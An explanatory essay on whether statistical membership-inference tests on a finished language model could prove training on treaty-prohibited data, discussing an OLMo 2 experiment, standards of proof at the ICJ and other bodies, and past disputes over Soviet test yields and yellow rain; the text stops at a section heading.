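# Statistical evidence that a language model was trained on prohibited data, and its use in treaty disputes

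## What a membership claim is and when a treaty would need one

A membership claim asserts that a developer trained a language model on a particular text or collection of texts. Authors make such claims against AI companies in copyright disputes, and researchers make them when they suspect that a model was trained on a benchmark's questions. States might one day make them too. If a treaty forbade training on certain data, one government could accuse a developer in another country of doing so, and a tribunal or panel would have to decide whether the accusation was true. It would probably look first at the developer's own records. If those were missing or nobody trusted them, it could use statistical methods to infer from the finished model what data went into it.

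A membership claim is about what a model was trained on, not what it can do. A model might answer questions about a pathogen well because its developer trained it on forbidden laboratory reports, or because it learned the same facts from textbooks and open journals. Only the first would be a breach. Training on forbidden material would be a breach even if it made the model no better at the subject.

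### What training does to a text's probability

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. After "The patient was taken to the", a model might give "hospital" a probability of 60% and "beach" almost none. During training, the developer's software feeds the model very large quantities of text in batches. After each batch, it slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The final weights combine the small adjustments from all the training documents and contain no list of those documents.

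To measure how well a model predicts a document, researchers take the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual token, and average over the document's T tokens:

L(d) = (1/T) × [ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2, given token 1) + … + ln p(token T, given all before it)]

This is the log-likelihood per token, measured in nats. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.69, −1.61, −2.30 and −0.92, and their average is −1.38. The average would be about the same if the model had given every token a probability of one in four. The closer the average is to zero, the more predictable the text is to the model.

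Training raises the log-likelihood of the documents in the training data, so a document that was included should score higher than it would have if left out. The score alone doesn't show whether training raised it, because a formulaic text scores high under almost any model, and a difficult one can score low even under a model trained on it. A clean measurement needs a second model, identical except that its training left the document out, and nobody has one outside the laboratory.

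Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came close to building one. They worked with OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose maker, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its data and training recipe. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair. They then re-ran a late stage of the model's training, which covered 50 billion tokens, and replaced some of the original text with the chosen documents. The twin was the institute's own run of that stage, which used the same data in the same order except where text had been replaced.

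A single exposure to a document left a small but real trace in the model. In the 4,832 pairs where the document was new to the model and was included in training once, the exposure raised log-likelihood by an average of 0.0221 nats per token relative to the partner left out, or about 2% more probability on each token. The included document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. These figures come from one billion-parameter model and one stage of training, and the researchers placed each document at the start of the model's context window, which they acknowledge makes detection easier.

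### From a score to a test

A membership test gives a document a score and flags the document as a member of the training data if the score passes a threshold. The score may be the document's log-likelihood under the tested model, or the amount by which that exceeds its log-likelihood under a reference model, a similar model that was not trained on the disputed data. Researchers call this a membership inference attack because it grew out of work on privacy, where the person running the test is an intruder.

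Two rates describe how well such a test works. If it flags 10 of 1,000 documents that were not in the training data (non-members), its false-positive rate is 1%. If it flags 38 of 1,000 training documents (members) at the same threshold, its true-positive rate is 3.8%. A stricter threshold lowers both rates. A third measure, the AUC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. If two members score 5 and 2, and two non-members score 3 and 1, the member scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1.

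Banaei and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.767 with the twin as their reference model, but their true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate was only 3.8%, the figure used in the example above. Both results are possible because training shifted nearly all the members' scores a little and hardly any of them a lot. The average difference within a pair was 0.0221 nats per token, with a standard deviation of 0.0309. A member's score usually rises, but seldom above the threshold, which a 1% false-positive rate places among the highest-scoring non-members.

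Error rates describe a test in general. To assess a particular result, statisticians start from a null hypothesis, the supposition that nothing happened, which here means that the developer did not train on the disputed documents. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Take ten disputed documents, each paired with one that the developer certainly did not use, and suppose that a coin flip alone decided which document in each pair became the disputed one. If the developer did not train on the disputed documents either, each has an even chance of scoring higher than its partner. Nine or more of the ten would do so in 11 of 1,024 equally likely outcomes, so the p-value for a result of nine is about 0.011. This is not the probability that the developer is innocent, which takes more information to work out.

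The coin flips in the Stockholm experiment served the same purpose. If training on a document had no effect, swapping the labels "in" and "out" within any pair should make no difference to the average, and the researchers could measure how much the average varied under random swapping. The real average was 40 standard deviations outside that range.

That result concerns thousands of documents at once, which leads to the second kind of test, dataset inference. It pools weak signals from many documents in a collection to test whether a developer trained on that collection. Pooling works because averaging reduces independent noise. Over 13 pairs, the spread of 0.0309 falls to about 0.0086 (a division by the square root of 13), so the effect of 0.0221 is about two and a half times the noise. Banaei and colleagues accordingly found that 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training 80% of the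 time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. They warn that 13 arbitrary documents would not work. The calculation assumes comparison documents that truly match the disputed ones, and a very close reference model.

### Agreements that would restrict training data

The usual example of data that governments might want to keep out of training is hazardous biology. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* assumes that a model's capabilities depend closely on the type of data it was trained on. It sorts pathogen data into five tiers by how much each type is likely to add to dangerous capabilities, and proposes technical restrictions for every tier. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) took up the subject in the journal *Science*, after more than 100 researchers had endorsed an appeal connected with the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference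 on biological safety. Under the proposed controls, most biological data would stay open and the rest would get the kind of protection that sensitive health records have now, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

Arms control is another case. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper on how states could check one another's compliance, includes among its hypothetical rules a limit on AI models specialised for military purposes. Negotiators might write this as a limit on the use of weapons data. Baker, Kulp and colleagues add that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications, in which case rules aimed at the largest models would not cover it.

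As of December 2026, no publicly known treaty restricts what data developers may train on, and no formal negotiations towards one are publicly known. The nearest instruments cover other matters. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI covers activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It had not entered into force by September 2026 because only the European Union had ratified it, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reported from Hungary. The United States and China plan to exchange practices for testing advanced models and to notify each other of serious incidents, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. Some analysts doubt that anything stronger will follow. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for an international agreement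 on AI and biological weapons as out of touch with reality. A treaty dispute over training data is therefore hypothetical for now, but before agreeing to a ban, negotiators would want to know whether compliance could be checked.

Published verification proposals help them only partly. In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, a state declares its large training runs, and a verifier checks that the declared data and code produced the declared model and that no large stock of chips is doing undeclared work. The verifier could use security features inside AI chips, devices that monitor data centres, whistleblowers, interviews and espionage. Once the verifier knows which data went in, it can test whether the data obeyed the rule. But the scheme covers only computing on the scale of thousands of chips over several months. Baker and colleagues note that it would cover a rule about 90% of a leading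 model's training data but might not cover a rule about 100% of the data, because a developer could break such a rule with very little computing.

A ban on one dataset is a rule of the second kind. A dataset of 10,000 documents, each 5,000 tokens long, contains 50 million tokens. The main training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small model, used 4 trillion, or 80,000 times as many. A verifier could therefore account for almost every hour of computing in a data centre and still miss training on a banned dataset of that size.

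Scher and Thiergart (2024) organise their survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, around three goals: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that an evaluation examined the right model. Checking the contents of the training data is not one of these goals.

### Why a state would turn to the finished model

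A complaining state would first ask for the developer's training records, because good records would settle most disputes sooner than any statistical test. But a developer that trained its model before the treaty took effect, or before the treaty's monitoring equipment was in place, may not have kept a complete list of its training data, and equipment installed later cannot observe a finished training run.

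The accused state may also refuse to hand over records. Training data is among a developer's most valuable secrets, and a government may regard some of it as a matter of national security, so refusal is not proof of guilt. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty could still treat a refusal to cooperate as a presumed violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. That would give the complaining state a remedy, but it would not establish whether anyone had trained on the prohibited data.

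The records may also be false. Deleting 10,000 entries from a list of many millions takes little skill, and Scher and Thiergart assume that the parties trying to defeat verification are well-resourced states. A verifier could in principle catch the deletion by rerunning parts of the training, but that requires computing facilities that both sides trust, and most of the methods in their survey still need years of development.

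Testing the finished model has an advantage over relying on this paperwork, because training alters the weights whatever the developer writes in its logs, and a developer that wants customers has to let outsiders put text through the model. But a test covers only the model it is run on, so a state that kept a second, secret model trained on the forbidden data would pass.

### A dispute over 10,000 documents

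Suppose a treaty controls certain hazardous biological material, including a dataset of 10,000 written laboratory reports that no developer may train on without a licence. (Pathogen data also includes genetic sequences and measurements, but the experiments described above concern mostly ordinary text.) A developer in one member state, the respondent, releases a language model. Another member state, the complainant, accuses the developer of training the model on the controlled dataset. The accusation rests on an intelligence report that the complainant will not show anyone, for fear of exposing its source.

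The developer denies it, saying that it trained on public and licensed text, including many published papers on the same subjects, and that this explains the model's knowledge. The developer holds no licence for the controlled dataset. The complainant asks a treaty panel to rule that a breach took place, and offers statistical tests of the model as evidence.

The complainant's choice of claim matters. Suppose its experts run a single-document test on all 10,000 reports and achieve the error rates of the Stockholm experiment. This is a generous assumption, since those rates depended on a twin model that no complainant would have. The test would flag about 100 reports if the developer had used none of them, and about 380 if it had used each one once. A complainant that brought the panel only its 100 most suspicious reports would therefore have shown nothing, because the test would flag about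 that many even if the developer were innocent.

The total is more informative, so the complainant pleads that the developer trained on the collection and does not try to name which reports it used. If the reports behaved independently, chance would move the total expected from an innocent developer, 100, up or down by only about 10, and could not plausibly explain 380. But results for reports on related subjects tend to rise together when a model trains on anything similar, such as the published papers that the developer admits to using. The two sides' experts would mainly argue about how much of the gap between 100 and 380 this explains. The treaty does not specify how sure the panel has to be.

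## Standards of proof between states

Before weighing the complainant's tests, the panel would need to establish the burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and the standard of proof, which determines how strong the evidence must be. International tribunals mostly agree that whoever asserts a fact has to prove it, but they differ on how strong the proof must be and often don't state the standard they apply.

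The complainant would therefore have to prove that the developer trained on the 10,000 reports. The developer would not have to prove that its model learned biology elsewhere, but it would have to prove any claim that it held a licence. Just Security's *Proving Genocide Burden Proof* describes a tactical choice that a respondent still faces when it has no legal burden. It can explain why the evidence does not support the accusation, or accept a higher risk of losing. If a developer attributed its model's scores to published papers but refused to list them, the panel would have little evidence to weigh against the complainant's explanation.

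### What the International Court of Justice requires

In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and Britain brought Albania before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), Britain first argued that Albania had colluded with Yugoslavia in laying the mines. The judges rejected this argument, holding that such a grave charge required more certainty than the evidence provided, according to IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016).

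The Court accepted Britain's second argument, that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. A state's exclusive control of its territory can make direct proof impossible for the victim, so the Court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". Albania's control did not shift the burden of proof, and the inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. The judges relied on Albania's close watch over the strait and on naval experts, who concluded that lookouts on the coast would have noticed the minelaying. They held Albania responsible because it knew of the mines and gave no warning.

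A complainant in a training-data dispute might argue that the respondent's government ordered the training. If the treaty obliges governments to stop their companies from training on controlled data, the complainant could instead argue that the government failed to meet that obligation. It would then have to show that the training took place and that the government knew about it or failed to take the care the treaty required, but not that the government ordered it. A test of the model is evidence only about whether the training took place.

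*Oil Platforms* (2003) is less encouraging for complainants. The United States had attacked Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, and claimed self-defence against Iranian attacks on shipping. Although it was the respondent, it had to prove those attacks because its defence relied on them. In one alleged attack, a mine damaged an American warship. The US navy had found other mines moored nearby, with serial numbers matching known Iranian mines. The Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and ruled that the United States had not proved its case. It did not explain what would have been conclusive, and Judge Rosalyn Higgins criticised it in a separate opinion for not stating the standard of proof. She thought the cases established only a general principle that graver charges require more confidence in the evidence.

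The Court was more explicit in *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007). It required "fully conclusive" evidence both that a state had committed genocide and that the killers' acts were legally the state's own. It applied a different standard, "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation", to the charges that Serbia had failed to prevent and punish genocide.

Genocide also requires an intent to destroy a group, which a government rarely puts in writing. In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), the Court held that judges may infer this intent from a pattern of conduct if it is the only inference they could reasonably draw. Croatia lost the case. According to Just Security's *Proving Genocide Party Presentation*, Serbia argued that the attacks were meant to drive Croats out of certain regions, which is a different purpose from destroying the group.

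The Court decided *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) on 19 November 2026. By nine votes to six, it held for the first time that a state had committed genocide, against the Rohingya minority during military operations in 2017. Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026) reports that the Court kept both standards from the Bosnian case, left the burden of proof on The Gambia, and kept the "only reasonable inference" test. Myanmar said it had been fighting insurgents, but the majority found that this could not explain what its forces did. Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) adds that the judges considered that the scale and methods of the violence went beyond an intention to punish the population.

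The six dissenters, working from the same record, found forced displacement and collective punishment to be reasonable explanations, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an online guide to the judgment and the dissent. Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) reports that they also complained that the majority had diluted the standard by accumulating contextual material. Even a strictly worded standard evidently leaves judges plenty of room to disagree about whether the evidence meets it.

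Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, argues that courts need a method for examining rival explanations, and should ask first whether the evidence supports the alternative and then whether the alternative excludes the accusation. In a membership claim, the developer's explanation that its model learned from published papers has some support, because the developer admits using them. It does not exclude the accusation, since a developer can train on both published papers and forbidden reports. But if the papers alone could produce the scores, the scores are poor evidence that the model also trained on the reports. A panel that required the accusation to be the only reasonable inference would then have to reject the claim, while a panel that asked only which explanation was more likely might accept it.

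Training on forbidden reports is much less serious than genocide, so a panel that followed the ICJ would probably not demand fully conclusive proof of an ordinary breach. It might demand nearly conclusive proof if the complainant alleged that the respondent's government had secretly ordered the training to develop a biological weapon. The complainant therefore has a good reason to allege only an ordinary breach.

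### When one side withholds evidence

An adverse inference is a conclusion that a tribunal draws against a party because that party withheld evidence. If the developer refuses to produce its training records, the panel might infer that the records would have hurt its case. The ICJ has been reluctant to draw such inferences. In the Corfu Channel dispute, Britain cited naval secrecy and refused to produce certain orders to its ships, and the judges declined to infer anything from the refusal beyond what the events showed. In the Bosnian case, Serbia produced minutes of its Supreme Defence Council with passages blacked out. Bosnia asked the Court to order full copies, and the Court declined. The vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, argued in his dissent that the Court should have either obtained the passages or drawn inferences from their absence.

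The Court went further in the Myanmar case, where The Gambia had no access to much of the evidence and Myanmar had kept out investigators and failed to investigate properly itself. According to Akin, the Court allowed itself freer inferences about matters that Myanmar controlled, without formally lowering the standard of proof or reversing the burden. The Gambia also had witnesses, satellite images and the reports of a United Nations fact-finding mission. *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (Opinio Juris, 2026) recounts Myanmar's objection that the mission had applied a lower standard of proof, so the Court could place "no reliance" on its findings. Aceris Law reports that the Court nevertheless treated the mission's factual reports as generally reliable, because of its methods and corroboration, but gave no weight to its legal conclusions.

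In the dispute over the 10,000 reports, a refusal to produce records could therefore strengthen a good test result but could hardly replace one. The weight of a refusal would depend on the reason for it. A developer that refused to let a neutral expert inspect its records in a secure room would invite more suspicion than one that refused only to send copies to a rival government. To treat secrets consistently, the panel should also give no weight to the complainant's secret intelligence report, which the panel cannot read and the respondent cannot answer.

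### Trade panels, claims commissions and votes

Panels at the World Trade Organization (WTO) start from a prima facie case, meaning evidence strong enough to win if the other side does not answer it. In *US – Wool Shirts and Blouses* (1997), the WTO's Appellate Body explained that once the complaining state has raised a presumption that its claim is true, the respondent must produce enough evidence to rebut it or lose. It added that the amount of evidence needed would vary from case to case. Prima facie proof is also used outside trade law. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) finds it among three standards in the case law of the International Court of Justice (ICJ).

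This approach would suit a dispute in which the respondent holds the records. The complainant could present a test result with properly matched comparison documents, and the developer would then have to respond. WTO panels may also draw inferences from a refusal to supply information. The Appellate Body confirmed this in *Canada – Aircraft* (1999), though it did not fault the panel in that case for declining to do so. A low threshold, however, could tempt states to accuse foreign developers on weak evidence just to extract their commercial secrets.

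The Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission, which decided claims arising from the two countries' war of 1998–2000, required "clear and convincing" evidence of serious violations of the laws of war. It rejected the higher standard used in criminal trials because it was judging states and could not convict individuals. When calculating compensation, it accepted less rigorous proof of the amounts. A training-data panel could likewise require strong proof that the developer used the collection but accept an estimate of how many reports it used.

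Under some treaties, governments vote on whether a state has complied. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and the 35 states on its Board of Governors decide whether a state has broken its inspection agreement. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, by 22 votes to one with 12 abstentions, and again in June 2025, by 19 votes to three with 11 abstentions. The members did not have to agree on a standard of proof, and a government may vote with an ally whatever it thinks of the evidence.

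Under the standard inspection agreement, the IAEA's Board can act without proof that a state diverted nuclear material. It need only find that the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". If a treaty on training data copied this wording, a developer's missing records could justify action against its government without any test of the model. However, the finding would establish only that the government had failed to show compliance, and an honest developer with poor records might also be unable to show it.

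The Chemical Weapons Convention separates technical findings from political ones. A member that suspects another of breaking the convention can ask for clarification or demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site on the other's territory. The Executive Council of 41 member states can stop the inspection within 12 hours by a three-quarters majority. Inspectors report the facts, and the Council considers whether anyone broke the convention. No state asked for such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years. For Syria, members instead created a special investigation team, which looked for "reasonable grounds to believe" that particular forces had used chemical weapons. After the team's first findings, the conference of all members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, in April 2021 to suspend Syria's voting rights.

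### Whether to put a number on the standard

None of these bodies has said that "fully conclusive" means 95% or that "clear and convincing" means 75%. Courts seldom attach numbers to their standards, apart from the common understanding that "more likely than not" means above 50%. This is awkward when a dispute depends on statistics, because the experts have to choose a false-positive rate before they run their tests, and it would help them to know what the panel will accept.

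Decision theory offers a way to choose the number, which Kaplan set out in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968). Let p be the probability that the developer trained on the reports, W the harm of wrongly condemning an innocent respondent, and M the harm of missing a real breach. Ruling against the respondent carries an expected harm of (1 − p) × W, and ruling in its favour carries p × M. The first is smaller when

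p > W / (W + M)

If wrongly finding a violation is as bad as missing a real one, the threshold for a finding is a 50% probability that the state violated the treaty. If a wrongful finding is four times as bad, the threshold is 80%. If negotiators set the threshold in the treaty, they would have to argue about the relative harm of the two errors before they knew which of them would be accused, and later panels would have less freedom to favour one side.

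Tribe made the best-known case against using numbers in legal proof in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971). He feared that a precise figure would crowd out evidence that nobody can quantify. A panel might have a test result with a calculated error rate and an engineer's testimony that she saw the reports on a company server, but no agreed way to put a number on her honesty. Tribe also worried about legitimacy. All courts sometimes condemn innocent parties, but a court that announces a 95% threshold openly accepts a certain rate of such mistakes in advance.

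Claims with several parts raise a further difficulty. Suppose the treaty sets the threshold at 75%, and the panel is 80% sure that the developer trained on the reports and 80% sure that the government failed in its duty to prevent this. Each part meets the threshold, but if the two questions are independent, the probability that both parts are true is only 64%. The treaty would have to specify whether the threshold applied to each part or to the whole claim.

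There is a stronger case for setting a numerical standard for the statistical test than for the panel's verdict. A treaty could require any test offered in evidence to have a false-positive rate below a stated limit, shown on models whose training data is known, and let the panel weigh the result alongside the other evidence.

### The gatecrasher objection

Even a high probability may be the wrong kind of evidence. Cohen gave the standard example in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 paid and 501 climbed the fence. The organisers issued no tickets, so nobody can tell who paid. They sue one spectator, picked at random, for the price of admission. The chance that he did not pay is 50.1%, which is more likely than not, yet few people think he should lose. If this evidence were enough, the organisers could win against all 1,000 spectators in turn,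 including the 499 who paid.

The equivalent in a treaty dispute would be an argument based on how common violations are in the industry. Suppose investigators learned that 60 of 100 developers had trained on the controlled dataset, but not which ones. The complainant could claim that any given developer was 60% likely to have broken the treaty. Most people would find this unfair to the other 40, who could do nothing to distinguish themselves from the violators.

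Kaye, in *The Paradox of the Gatecrasher and Other Stories* (1979), replied that organisers who could have issued tickets and questioned witnesses, but offer only a headcount, give the judge reason to doubt their case. Ruling against them also encourages litigants to gather better evidence. On this view, a complainant that relied on industry figures without testing the model should lose mainly because it could have gathered better evidence. The reply is weaker if no better evidence could exist, since a verdict against the spectator would still seem unfair.

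Thomson objects instead, in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), that the headcount has no causal connection with what this spectator did. If a witness had seen him climb the fence, his climbing would have caused her testimony. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher ask in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012) whether the evidence would have been different if the accused had behaved differently. The headcount would support much the same accusation against a spectator who had paid, so relying on it gives nobody a reason to pay.

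Schauer is less troubled by the problem. In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), he argues that all evidence rests on generalisations, including eyewitness testimony, which has value only because people with a clear view usually identify others correctly. Courts also accept DNA matches, whose force depends on how rare the matching profile is in the population.

A membership test does better than the headcount on each of these accounts, because it examines the accused developer's own model and training on the reports would have changed the scores. But such a test can still fail when judged by Enoch and his colleagues' question. If the disputed reports differ from the comparison documents in date or style, they might score higher even under a model that was never trained on them. The result would then be about as informative as the headcount, however small the p-value. The panel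 also can't avoid general statistics altogether, because turning a test result into a probability of breach requires some estimate of how likely the breach was beforehand. The objection is a good reason to refuse a case built on that estimate alone, but not to exclude a sound test of the model.

### The standards compared

The percentages that scholars cite come largely from surveys of American judges. McCauliff's *Burdens of Proof* (1982) reported average answers of about 55% for "preponderance of the evidence" (more likely than not), 75% for "clear and convincing" and 90% for "beyond reasonable doubt". In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Judge Jack Weinstein published estimates from colleagues on his court, who put "beyond reasonable doubt" anywhere from 76% to 95%. These figures apply to disputes between states only by analogy, and no international court has adopted them.

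| Standard | Where tribunals or investigators use it | What it asks for | Probability attached (all contested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds to believe | Chemical weapons investigators in Syria | A sound basis for the conclusion, even if others remain possible | About 40–50%, by analogy with "probable cause" in US law |
| Prima facie case | WTO panels | Enough evidence to win if the respondent does not answer | No agreed figure |
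| Balance of probabilities | Some ICJ cases, often without saying so | More likely than not | Just over 50%; 55% in McCauliff's survey |
| Clear and convincing | Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission | Well above more likely than not | About 60–75% |
| High level of certainty | ICJ, on the duties to prevent and punish genocide | Certainty that matches the seriousness of the charge | No agreed figure |
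| Fully conclusive | ICJ, on the commission of genocide | Judges fully convinced; any inferred intent must be the only reasonable inference | About 76–95%, if equated with "beyond reasonable doubt" |
| Finding by vote | IAEA Board of Governors | Enough votes | None |

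## How statistical evidence has fared in earlier compliance disputes

Governments have brought statistical evidence into treaty disputes before, with mixed results. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of testing nuclear weapons above an agreed limit and of backing toxin warfare in Southeast Asia. Both charges relied on measurements whose normal range the United States had misjudged or hardly studied. Nuclear inspectors and anti-doping authorities use statistics more routinely. They choose their error rates in advance and treat an alarm as a reason to investigate.

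### Soviet nuclear tests and Nevada rock

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the explosive energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. Neither country had ratified it by the mid-1980s, but both said they would respect the limit. In March 1987 President Reagan reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation". The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical matters, examined this charge in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988).

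American analysts estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves. Distant stations recorded the waves, and the analysts averaged the recordings into a magnitude and converted it to kilotons with a formula fitted to explosions of known yield, most of them in Nevada. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the Nevada formula for large explosions:

log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95

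The largest Soviet tests after 1976 had magnitudes of about 6.2, which the formula converts to roughly 630 kilotons, more than four times the limit. But the rock deep beneath Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the waves' energy, while the rock beneath the main Soviet site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is cold and transmits it well. A bomb of the same size therefore produces a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan. Seismologists correct for this by subtracting a bias from the Soviet magnitude before using the formula. Because the scale is logarithmic, a small change in the bias makes a large difference to the yield:

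| Bias subtracted | Corrected magnitude | Calculated yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.20 | 631 kilotons |
| 0.20 | 6.00 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 5.85 | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 5.75 | 173 kilotons |

According to Evernden and Marsh, the US government adopted a bias of 0.2 in 1977, although the evidence already pointed to at least 0.4. They put the bias for Semipalatinsk at 0.45. Evernden had helped discover the bias and was hardly neutral, but surface waves, which largely bypass the hot rock, and the travel times of waves through the Earth both gave about 0.45. The Office of Technology Assessment put the offset between the two countries' sites at 0.3 to 0.4, and noted that the government had raised its correction several times as evidence accumulated.

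Some doubt remained even with a bias of 0.45. Evernden and Marsh calculated an average of about 175 kilotons for the five largest tests at Semipalatinsk. They thought small errors in the formula or differences in the rock could explain that figure. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and his colleagues, using somewhat different inputs, calculated an average of just under 150 kilotons for the six largest.

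The most informative check was to apply the same method to American tests. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 appeared to exceed the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the correction used, and so did about the same number of American tests. Measurement error alone would produce this pattern if both countries often tested close to the limit, since about half of all explosions exactly at the limit would measure slightly above it.

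The accusers had a better argument that didn't depend on comparing Soviet tests with those in Nevada. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, published by the Heritage Foundation, pointed out that explosions at the same Soviet site share the same bias, so analysts can compare them accurately. Magnitudes at Semipalatinsk had risen from about 5.8 just after the limit took effect in 1976 to 6.2 a few years later, which implies that yields had roughly tripled. If the early tests had been at the limit, the later ones were far above it. But nobody had shown that they were at the limit, and a bias of 0.45 puts the early tests at about 55 kilotons. Magnitudes might have risen because the Soviet Union moved its larger tests to Semipalatinsk from its Arctic site.

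Officials also confused random error with systematic error. The Defense Department told the Senate that its estimates were uncertain by a factor of two, so a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that a 300-kiloton test would be measured at 150 or less under one time in 40, and that this would happen for all three of three such tests about once in 64,000. This calculation works only for random errors, which vary from one test to the next. A wrong bias correction shifts every estimate in the same direction, so including more tests doesn't reduce the error. Dataset inference has the same weakness if the disputed documents differ systematically from the comparison documents.

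In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, in Nevada on 17 August and at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. American scientists used CORRTEX, which estimates yield to within a factor of about 1.3 from how fast the shock wave crushes a cable in a nearby hole. Seismologists could then check the bias in seismic yield estimates directly by comparing the measured yield at Semipalatinsk with the magnitude recorded at distant stations. A better estimate of the bias would improve the yield estimates for all earlier tests there, although one explosion could not settle the size of each.

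The White House, by contrast, used its statement on the second explosion to urge the Soviet Union to accept routine use of CORRTEX, which it called "our preferred method" (Reagan Library, 1988). In 1974 American officials had considered a factor-of-two uncertainty good enough to verify the treaty. By 1987 they were asking for a factor of 1.3, the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX, and many observers suspected that they had chosen the standard to fit the instrument.

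The treaty entered into force in December 1990 with new verification rules. Van der Vink and Paine report that the negotiations changed attitudes towards Soviet compliance, and accuse opponents of a test ban of misrepresenting the uncertainties for political ends. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so his account is partly a defence of his own conclusions.

### Yellow rain

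In September 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused Soviet-backed forces in Laos and Cambodia of using toxins against Hmong villagers and Khmer Rouge soldiers (Meselson and Robinson 2008, *The Yellow Rain Affair*). Refugees had described aircraft spraying a yellow material that fell like rain and made people ill. According to Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, the US case relied heavily on interviews with these refugees and on samples of the suspected agent.

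The CIA sent samples from an alleged attack site in Laos to a University of Minnesota laboratory, which detected three trichothecenes, poisons made by moulds that infest grain. The magazine Fungi reports that the concentrations and mixtures were "not known to occur in nature". That was weaker evidence than it sounded, since a mixture may be unknown in nature only because few people have looked for it in the right place.

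The US government did collect control samples from outside the attack areas, and an official told The Harvard Crimson's *Prof Renews Yellow Rain Controversy* that none contained such toxins. But there were too few of them to prove much. Leaving aside samples known to contain pollen, laboratories found trichothecenes in three of 60 environmental samples from alleged attack sites and in none of 16 controls. Suppose the toxins were equally common in both places. The chance that all three positive samples would come from the attack sites is then

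(60/76) × (59/75) × (58/74) ≈ 0.49

This result is about as informative as a coin flip. Seven further samples contained pollen, and three of those tested positive. Including all seven lowers the figure to about 0.26, which is still weak evidence. The controls were also a poor match for the attack samples. At least nine came from a different season, and the controls included no bee droppings.

The yellow spots were full of pollen. Scientists at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence laboratory, noticed this in January 1982 and came to believe that the spots were honeybee faeces, according to Meselson's 1984 memo *Visit to Porton*. Ashton, Meselson and colleagues reached the same conclusion from the pollen, the behaviour of Asian honeybees and Hmong descriptions of yellow rain. The researchers were caught in one shower of faeces from a swarm that lasted five minutes and left about 200 spots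 per square metre on their clothes and Land Rover, according to a newspaper report, *Scientists call “yellow rain” claim a lot of old bee faeces*. In 1986 the British government announced that Porton had found no trichothecenes in its own samples.

The bee theory accounts for the yellow spots better than for the toxin. Chester Mirocha, the Minnesota scientist who had tested samples for the US government, told The Harvard Crimson that the leaves on which he found toxins had no yellow spots, so Meselson's findings were irrelevant. Natural mould might account for some positive results, and laboratory error for others, but the refugees' reports of illness and death would still need an explanation. The Soviet Union denied the charge, which the United States has never formally withdrawn, and a first United Nations investigation was inconclusive.

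Meselson and Robinson call the allegation discredited. They were leading participants in the argument, but they seem to be right about the samples. The toxin results did not distinguish alleged attack sites from other places, and Porton did not reproduce them. This does not prove that no attack took place. The dispute might have ended much sooner if several laboratories had received unlabelled samples from alleged attack sites, untouched forest and places where bees had swarmed, and had reported their results before learning where each sample came from.

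### Nuclear material that does not add up

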